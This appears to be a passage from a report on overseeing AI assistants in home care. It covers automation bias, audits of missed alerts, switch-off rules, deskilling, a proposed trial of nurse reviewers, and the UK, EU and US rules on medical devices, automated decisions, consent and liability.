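Someone must also look at clients for whom the software raised no alert. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right*, a legal article, describes a study in which cancer doctors took the absence of a computer prompt as reassurance when a mammogram was ambiguous. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that systems that give no answer when unsure reduce the harm from automation bias overall but make people miss more real cases.

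Random checks will find few of the clients the software misses. In the example, 942 clients have no alert on a given day and two of them are deteriorating. Ten random checks a day would take 100 minutes and find one of these clients about every seven weeks. Such checks can show whether the software is getting worse, but the agency should also review every emergency admission that came without an alert. A language model could help select cases for the auditor, although *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* warns that an AI system may share the errors of the system it evaluates.

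When wrong advice harms a client or nearly does, the worker or reviewer reports it the same day. The agency keeps the log, tells the client or family, and sends the case to the supplier so other agencies using the software can learn of it. Near misses belong in these reports because they are more common than injuries and show the same faults.

Finally, the agency writes down in advance when it will switch the assistant off, and gives the manager on duty the power to do so without the supplier's help. Sensible conditions include one case in which the assistant described an emergency as less serious than it was, reviewers missing their deadlines for an hour, and a new model version that nobody has tested. The agency can also set a limit on errors. If it audits 200 pieces of advice a month and expects 5% to be wrong, it should find about ten errors. It would find 18 or more by chance in about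 one month in a hundred, so 18 is a good reason to stop and investigate. When the assistant is off, workers go back to the paper checklist and the phone, and they need to practise with both beforehand.

### Deskilling

Catching the assistant's mistakes depends on people who can still recognise illness without it. Lacey's contributors worried about complacency and deskilling, particularly among students and newly qualified staff who use AI before they have learned to record, analyse and judge for themselves. Turnover in home care is so high that many of an agency's workers could soon have no such skills to lose, because they will never have done the job without an assistant.

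The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that sometimes become cancer. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* describes a plausible mechanism in which people put less effort into considering alternatives after seeing a fluent recommendation, and may come to rely on it instead of searching themselves.

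Workers can also learn from an assistant, as clinicians in Kenya seem to have done from Penda's alerts. This may depend on whether they keep practising their skills, as a clinician does when she writes her own notes before reading the software's criticism. A worker who waits for the app to tell her what to look for doesn't get that practice.

Recording the worker's judgement before showing the assistant's advice lets the agency find out which is happening. It can compare the share of urgent cases that workers recognised unaided in the first month with the share a year later. If that share falls, the agency should retrain its staff using filmed visits and no assistant. Reviewers need similar practice, because a nurse who spends every shift on alerts rarely sees a client who is well and may slowly lose her sense of what is normal for a frail person.

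### A trial of review

Researchers can plant errors safely only if no real client depends on the answer. A good trial would therefore give nurses 200 realistic visit records, with wrong advice attached to ten of them. This is closer to real use than an experiment in which half the advice is wrong, because people probably check less carefully when errors are rare. In some of the ten, the note would omit the vital fact, and the nurse could learn it only by phoning an actor playing the care worker.

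The researchers would randomly assign the nurses to one of three groups: no AI advice, advice shown immediately, or advice shown after the nurse has recorded a judgement. Each nurse would have ten minutes per record for half of the records and two minutes for the other half, for a total of about 20 hours over several shifts. The researchers would count the errors the nurses caught, the good advice they changed for the worse and the urgent clients they recognised. The group without AI is essential because a nurse who catches 60% of the assistant's errors may still miss more urgent clients than a nurse who never saw its advice.

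The trial would need about 30 nurses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 75%, if decisions by the same nurse are moderately correlated. A parallel trial should test care workers, who would visit an actor instead of reading records.

Nurses who know they are in a trial will be more careful, so the agency should continue the test in its own service by occasionally adding a fictional client to the review queue with wrong advice from the assistant. Airports do something similar when they insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans. The nurses would know about the practice but not which client is fictional, and a supervisor would remove the record before it delayed anyone's care. If nurses caught 60% of the planted errors in the trial but only 30% on a busy Monday morning, the agency should base its staffing on the 30% figure.

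## What laws, regulators and official guidance require

No British law obliges an agency to test its reviewers with fictional clients, or even to have a nurse review an assistant's advice. The UK has no law specific to AI. As McLaughlin, Dickie and Wallace (2026), in *Interim Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, explain to Scottish health boards and councils, each regulator applies existing law in its own sector. These are the main binding rules in December 2026:

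| Law | Where it applies | Who must follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | Great Britain | Suppliers whose software is a medical device |
| UK GDPR, as amended in 2025 | UK | Anyone who handles clients' personal data |
| Regulated Activities Regulations 2014 | England | Registered care agencies |
| Care Act 2014 and its regulations | England | Councils |
| Mental Capacity Act 2005 | England and Wales | Anyone who cares for a person who may lack capacity |
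| EU AI Act | EU, and suppliers elsewhere whose systems' output is used there | Suppliers and users; most duties for high-risk systems start in 2027 or 2028 |

### When the assistant is a medical device

Under British law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, preventing, monitoring, treating or alleviating disease, among other uses. The maker's labels, instructions and advertising establish that intention. In its guidance *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), the UK's medical device regulator, the MHRA, applies this test to tools that turn speech into text. A tool that only summarises a conversation for a clinician to check is not a device, but it becomes one if the maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning".

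A disclaimer does not stop software from counting as a device. One of the examples is a summary tool with an optional "insights" feature that suggests diagnoses. It counts as a device even though it displays a warning that the feature does not replace traditional diagnosis. A supplier that promises on its website to spot infections early therefore can't avoid the rules by adding "not medical advice" to its app.

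Decision-support software may also fall outside the medical device rules, depending on who uses it. According to the MHRA, it may not be a device if it only gives a health professional reference information, because the professional ultimately relies on their own knowledge. An earlier edition of the regulator's general software guidance, *Medical device stand-alone software including apps (including IVDMDs)*, takes the same approach to software that explains options and leaves a health care professional to choose. Home care workers usually aren't health professionals and may have no medical knowledge to rely on, so a supplier would struggle to use this argument for software they use. None of the examples in the 2026 guidance involves a home care worker.

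Applied to the uses of AI in home care, the British definition gives roughly these answers, though only the first three rows come close to the regulator's own examples:

| What the software does | Medical device in Great Britain? |
|---|---|
| Turns a dictated note into text | No |
| Summarises notes without adding anything | No, unless the supplier makes medical claims |
| Displays a paper checklist unchanged | No, if it does nothing else |
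| Calculates hours of care | Probably not, as it decides on a service |
| Predicts falls | Unclear |
| Tells a worker how urgently to seek help | Very probably |

It is unclear whether a tool that predicts falls is a medical device. The definition of a medical device covers preventing disease, but for injuries it lists only diagnosis, monitoring, treatment, alleviation and compensation, so a supplier could argue that it doesn't cover predicting a fall. That argument would be weaker if the tool also looked for the infection or drug effect that made the client unsteady.

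If the software is a medical device, its class determines who checks that it complies. An approved body must certify devices in Class IIa and above, while manufacturers of devices in Class I, the lowest class, normally declare compliance themselves. Much software has been in Class I under the British rules, so an agency told that an app is "a registered medical device" should ask for its class and clinical evidence.

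New features can also turn an ordinary product into a medical device. If a note-taking app gains a button that suggests what to do next, for example, the supplier has to reassess it. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* describes a workshop where the regulator discussed how to catch such changes early. The concern is greatest with language models, which can give medical advice they weren't designed to give. The MHRA expects manufacturers to prevent this by design before they turn to warnings, which it calls the lowest level of risk reduction. An app that can display only five messages approved by a nurse fits that advice much better than an open chatbot with a warning.

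### The American exemption

In the United States, Congress removed some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device in 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the American regulator revised in January, explains how it applies the exemption. The software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from medical instruments.
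- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

A tool for home care workers has trouble meeting the last two. The exemption covers health care professionals, and an aide with 75 hours of training and no clinical licence is very unlikely to count as one. Even if she did, she often couldn't tell whether the software had picked the right protocol.

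Software that loses the exemption is a device only if it also meets the general definition. A scheduling app would not meet it, but an app that uses a client's symptoms to advise on treatment or urgency probably would. The FDA can still choose not to enforce its rules against products it considers low-risk.

Under both the old guidance and the 2026 revision, software fails the third condition if it gives a "specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output or directive", according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026). But the FDA will now ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a health care provider, as National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports. This change does not help a supplier whose users are aides. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support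 (CDS) software guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental deregulatory shift.

The exemption does not cover software for urgent decisions, whoever makes them. The FDA still regulates this software as a device, partly because automation bias can lead clinicians to rely on it too heavily when they are short of time, according to JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* (2026). Products such as CareXM's assistant for triage nurses may therefore fall outside the exemption if a nurse uses them to decide whether a caller needs an ambulance.

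### Who must oversee it under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has the most detailed oversight duties, but they apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Two of its listed high-risk uses matter for home care. The first is deciding, for a public authority, whether someone qualifies for essential public services, or whether to grant, reduce or withdraw them. These services would include a publicly funded care package. The second is triage of emergency patients, including sorting emergency calls. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is also high-risk if an outside body must assess the device before sale.

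The supplier of a high-risk system must design it so that a person can oversee it effectively. Under Article 14, the overseer must be able to do the following, as appropriate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system

The organisation that uses the system must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An agency would not meet this requirement if it chose an on-call manager who could see the alerts but had no power to change them. The organisation must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months and tell people when a system on the high-risk list helps to make decisions about them.

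These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Until then, home care agencies in the EU must follow medical device and data protection law but not Article 14.

The Act also excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. A points table that officials drew up by hand could therefore be used to cut a client's visits without falling under Article 14, although it might do the same harm as an AI system. Australia's health department makes a similar distinction when it says its funding tool is not AI.

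The EU AI Act applies to a foreign supplier that sells its system in the EU or whose system's output is used there. This includes a Glasgow supplier that sells an app to a care agency in Cork. McLaughlin and colleagues tell Scottish organisations that many UK companies must comply when their systems affect EU markets or citizens, but citizenship is a poor guide to whether the Act applies. A Glasgow agency does not fall under it just because one client is an Italian citizen.

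### Meaningful human involvement in UK data law

UK data protection law covers simple formulas as well as AI. Since February 2026, it has treated a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Stricter rules apply when such a decision is significant, meaning it has a legal or similarly serious effect. Cutting a client's visits from three a day to two would almost certainly count as significant.

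Care decisions nearly always use health information, which the law gives extra protection. An organisation may use this information to make a significant, solely automated decision in only two cases. The first is where the client has given explicit consent. The second is where there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. In both cases, the organisation must tell the client about the decision and let them comment on it, ask for a person to intervene, and contest the result.

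Much therefore depends on what counts as "meaningful" human involvement. If a council officer reads the assessment, knows how the tool reached its figure and can change it, the decision is not solely automated and the special safeguards don't apply. An officer who approves 60 care packages an hour without opening the records has very little meaningful involvement. The law only requires people to consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using software to evaluate someone's characteristics, such as their health. It sets no minimum review time or qualification. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data law, was reviewing its AI guidance in August 2026, according to McLaughlin and colleagues.

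Some councils make their own commitments to human oversight. Stockport Council says in *AI and automated tools* that when an automated process helps with a decision, an authorised officer checks the information and makes the final decision, and residents can ask for a person to review it. This is clearer than the law, but residents would still need to know how closely the officer checks the information.

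EU law may be stricter when people simply accept a score. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. If courts apply the same reasoning to care, having a person sign off on a score would not be enough to avoid the rules on automated decisions.

### Assessors under the Care Act

In England, the Care and Support (Assessment) Regulations 2014 require councils to ensure that anyone who assesses care needs has the skills, knowledge and competence for that particular assessment and has had appropriate training. The council must also consult someone with expertise in the client's condition when the condition calls for it. Anyone who assesses a deafblind person must have specific training.

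The regulations were written for human assessors, so a council could not satisfy them by showing that its software performs well. They don't prohibit assessors from using AI to draft their write-ups. But they predate these tools and don't require assessors to know that a language model can change "needs someone beside her" to "independent". A council could reasonably treat that knowledge as part of the competence the job now requires.

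The courts have begun to examine how social workers use such drafts. In Cornwall Council v M and F, a 2026 case about care orders for three children, an independent social worker admitted that Microsoft Copilot had generated one entire report from her notes. Two of her reports still contained the software's comments on its own drafting, including a remark that one version was more likely to withstand cross-examination. The Family Court gave her evidence little weight, partly because the comments showed that she had not checked the text properly, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court Gives Little Weight To Expert Evidence* (2026). Although this case concerned children, someone assessing an adult for a care package could face the same questions at a hearing.

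### What the Care Quality Commission expects

The Care Quality Commission (CQC) can enforce its regulations against a home care agency whether or not the agency uses AI. CQC's *Artificial intelligence in health and social care*, last updated on 21 May 2026, lists the regulations that matter most for AI: person-centred care, dignity and respect, consent, safe care and treatment, and good governance. The regulation on safe care and treatment requires the agency to make sure that its equipment is safe, and CQC counts AI as equipment. CQC can prosecute an agency if unsafe care causes avoidable harm.

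The Commission also sets out principles that it says providers must follow to use AI in line with those regulations. AI may support human decisions but not replace them. The agency must continuously monitor and evaluate the AI's output, train the staff who use it, investigate problems and have a clear way of dealing with harm. It should tell clients what part AI plays in their care and offer them a non-digital alternative if they need one. The principles are the regulator's view of how to comply, so an agency that ignored them would struggle to defend itself after an accident.

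They are still very general. "Continuously monitored" could mean a nurse who reads every alert or a manager who looks at a chart once a month. The Commission lists extra workload among the risks of human oversight but doesn't say how much staff time an agency should allow. It published draft assessment frameworks in March 2026 and may add AI guidance for particular kinds of provider.

The Care Quality Commission (CQC) does not assess or approve products, so a supplier that advertises an app as "CQC-approved" is making a false claim. Buyers also cannot judge software by the good inspection rating of an agency that uses it.

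### What governments advise

The health department's guidance of 29 September 2026 says that a member of care staff "must" review a care plan drafted by AI. The guidance is advisory, so "must" has no legal force of its own. But an agency that used an unchecked plan which left out a client's swallowing problem could be in breach of the regulations on safe care and good governance. The guidance also says that evidence for truly personalised AI care plans is limited.

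Some of the Department of Health and Social Care's advice is less careful. It says that AI-backed sensors can "think independently", much like a human, and alert caregivers. This could lead a manager to expect judgement from a device that may only have detected an unusual pattern of movement.

On 20 November, the Department of Health and Social Care and the Department for Education published joint guidance for adults' and children's services in England, with a short guide for practitioners. The Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026) describes the guidance as non-statutory and aimed mainly at councils, though its principles also apply to other care organisations. In the Department of Health and Social Care's announcement, Isabelle Trowler, the chief social worker for children, says that organisations "must take responsibility for governing, implementing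 and supporting" the use of AI, which puts the duty on employers rather than individual workers.

The difference between statutory and non-statutory guidance matters to councils because they have to follow statutory guidance under the Care Act unless they have a good reason not to. In mid-2026, Sutton Council's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Adult Social Care* noted that there was no statutory guidance on AI in adult social care, and the November document did not change that.

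Scotland's interim guidance is a letter of 17 August 2026 to the heads of health boards, councils and the partnerships that run joint services. In it, McLaughlin and colleagues encourage every organisation to have a group with mixed expertise, which can be an existing one, oversee AI. They want trade unions involved as early as possible, and they ask organisations to check whether a tool's features make it a medical device. They do not see AI on its own as a way to cut staff numbers. A full framework will follow. Social Care Wales' *AI Guide for the social care sector in Wales*, which is less formal, tells workers that they should use their own judgement to make the final decisions.

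In a Care England survey of 26 care leaders, respondents named unclear and inconsistent governance requirements as the greatest obstacle to using AI, and did not feel empowered by regulators and commissioners, Lepone reports. The survey came out in October, before the joint guidance. That guidance is mainly for councils, so a small home care agency still has to work out for itself how to apply it with one manager on call. Councils also wanted clearer routes for sharing what they learn and raising problems, according to Lacey.

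### Consent and mental capacity

The 86-year-old woman with dementia may be able to choose her breakfast but not weigh up the risks of software that analyses her notes. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, others must judge her capacity separately for each decision. They must assume that she can make the decision unless they establish that she can't, and must take all practicable steps to help her before reaching that conclusion. She lacks capacity if an impairment of her mind or brain prevents her from understanding the relevant information, remembering it long enough to decide, weighing it up or communicating her choice.

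If she lacks capacity, the decision must be in her best interests and take account of her wishes, feelings and values. Someone she has legally appointed to decide about her health and welfare may have the final say. Her daughter does not have that power automatically, but the person deciding should normally consult the daughter.

Consent to care is separate from the legal basis for using data. An agency does not usually need a client's consent to keep care notes, because data law allows it to use health information to provide social care. It must still tell the client how it uses the notes. If a new use is likely to pose a high risk to clients, the agency must assess that risk before the use begins. Explicit consent matters if the agency wants software to make a significant decision alone. A client who doesn't understand the arrangement can't give valid consent to it, so agencies should not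 build a service that depends on explicit consent.

Capacity also matters when the assistant recommends seeing a doctor and the woman refuses. Software should not decide that she lacks capacity. The Act protects a worker who gives care without consent only if the worker takes reasonable steps to establish whether the client can decide and reasonably believes that the client can't. A label on a screen is not enough to meet that test, particularly when sudden confusion may pass within days.

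A 2026 Supreme Court decision changed how the law treats deprivation of liberty, meaning care so restrictive that it needs legal authority. The government responded that the Mental Capacity Act and the Care Act still apply and told practitioners to avoid "superficial or rushed assessments", according to Mondaq's *The Government’s AGNI Response*. This affects agencies that use door alarms or movement sensors, because a device that lets staff stop someone from leaving home may restrict the person's freedom as well as protect them.

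### Who answers for harm

Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare* reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts chaired by a senior judge, has confirmed that AI has no legal personality in England and Wales. An injured client therefore has to bring a claim against a person or an organisation.

The agency is usually the party most likely to be sued. An employer is liable for its employees' negligence at work, and it may also be at fault itself for choosing an unsuitable tool, training staff badly or leaving an alert unanswered. It can't defend itself just by showing that the worker followed the app if a careful agency would not have used that app.

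A worker can be personally liable too, but claimants normally sue the employer, which has insurance. A court would ask what a reasonably careful care worker would have done. Following approved advice about mild sleepiness would count in her favour, but leaving a client she couldn't wake would not, whatever advice the screen showed. Wilful neglect by a care worker is a crime, but this does not cover honest mistakes. Home care workers in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland must register with a professional body that can investigate them, but England has no such register.

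The supplier's liability is the least certain. Its contract may limit what the agency can recover, but in the UK a business can't use a contract to exclude its own liability for death or injury caused by negligence. The client would still have to prove that the supplier owed her a duty of care and that its software caused the harm. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, but it is unclear whether that covers software on its own. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

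A council that pays for care keeps its own duties under the Care Act, including for any assessment it has delegated to another organisation. It is not automatically legally responsible for every mistake the care agency makes, but a claim against it would be stronger if it had required the agency to use a particular AI assistant or ignored reports that the software was missing urgent cases.

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA set up, received evidence from 761 people and organisations. Depending on the group, between 77% and 88% of respondents said the legal framework was insufficient or had significant gaps, according to Mondaq.

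MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) followed in September with 44 recommendations. These include that manufacturers and health care providers should divide their responsibilities clearly in contracts and that providers should train staff to use AI, according to Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare*. On 6 October, MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) accepted all 44 but made no immediate change to the law, according to Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026). So a home care agency that buys an assistant this winter must write the division of responsibility into its own contract. McLaughlin and colleagues give Scottish organisations similar advice about contracts for AI note-taking tools.

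### "This can wait until tomorrow"

Suppose an English agency's app reads the Tuesday note about the 86-year-old woman's sleepiness and displays "This can wait until tomorrow." The worker leaves, and that evening an ambulance takes the woman to hospital with pneumonia. The rules would apply roughly as follows:

| Question | Likely answer | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Is the app a medical device? | Very probably, because it uses symptoms to advise on seeking treatment | Binding |
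| Does the EU AI Act apply? | No, if the app is used only in England | Binding |
| Was this a solely automated decision? | Probably not, if the worker was free to ring someone and knew enough to judge | Binding, but unclear |
| Did a clinician have to approve the message? | No rule specifically requires it | – |
| Did the agency have to monitor the app? | Yes, as part of safe care and good governance | Binding, with the details left to guidance |
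| Who would the woman sue? | The agency first, and perhaps the supplier | Binding, but untested |

In the United States, the same app would not qualify for the exemption for decision-support software, because an aide reads the message and because the decision may be urgent. In the EU, a supplier would probably need an outside body to assess the app as a medical device, and that requirement would make the app high-risk from August 2028. If regulators also treated it as emergency triage, the duties for high-risk systems would start in December 2027.

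Rewording the message might change its legal status without making it much safer. A supplier could replace it with "No urgent concerns recorded" and call the app a record-keeping tool, but the worker would probably still leave. Under the British test, the regulator would look at how the supplier presents and markets the app, but it has published no example of reassurance given to an unqualified worker and should add one.

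Data protection law has a similar gap. It protects people from significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement, but the software only advises and the worker decides. If she has no clinical knowledge and can't reach anyone by phone, her involvement may not be meaningful in practice. The law also doesn't specify whether a one-night delay counts as a significant decision, although it could be fatal for a frail client with pneumonia.

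None of the binding rules sets a maximum rate of missed emergencies, a reviewer's qualifications or a time limit for answering an alert. A council could set these requirements for its own clients in its contracts with agencies. Eichler (2026) reports, in *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work*, that social workers interviewed by the Ada Lovelace Institute about transcription tools held widely varying views on who is responsible for checking the output.

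Some workers are outside much of this system. In England, people who directly employ their own care assistants do not have to register with the Care Quality Commission, and neither do the assistants. If one of these assistants asks a public chatbot about a symptom, no agency monitors the answers. The same is true of many of the 1.5 million independent providers in the United States.

Reporting is also patchy. Mondaq reports that Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which people report problems with medicines and medical devices, already covers AI that is a medical device, but that many clinicians don't know this. Home care workers are even less likely to know. If the app is not a medical device, its failures fall outside that part of the scheme, so one agency could discover that it gives too little weight to sleepiness while another goes on using it.
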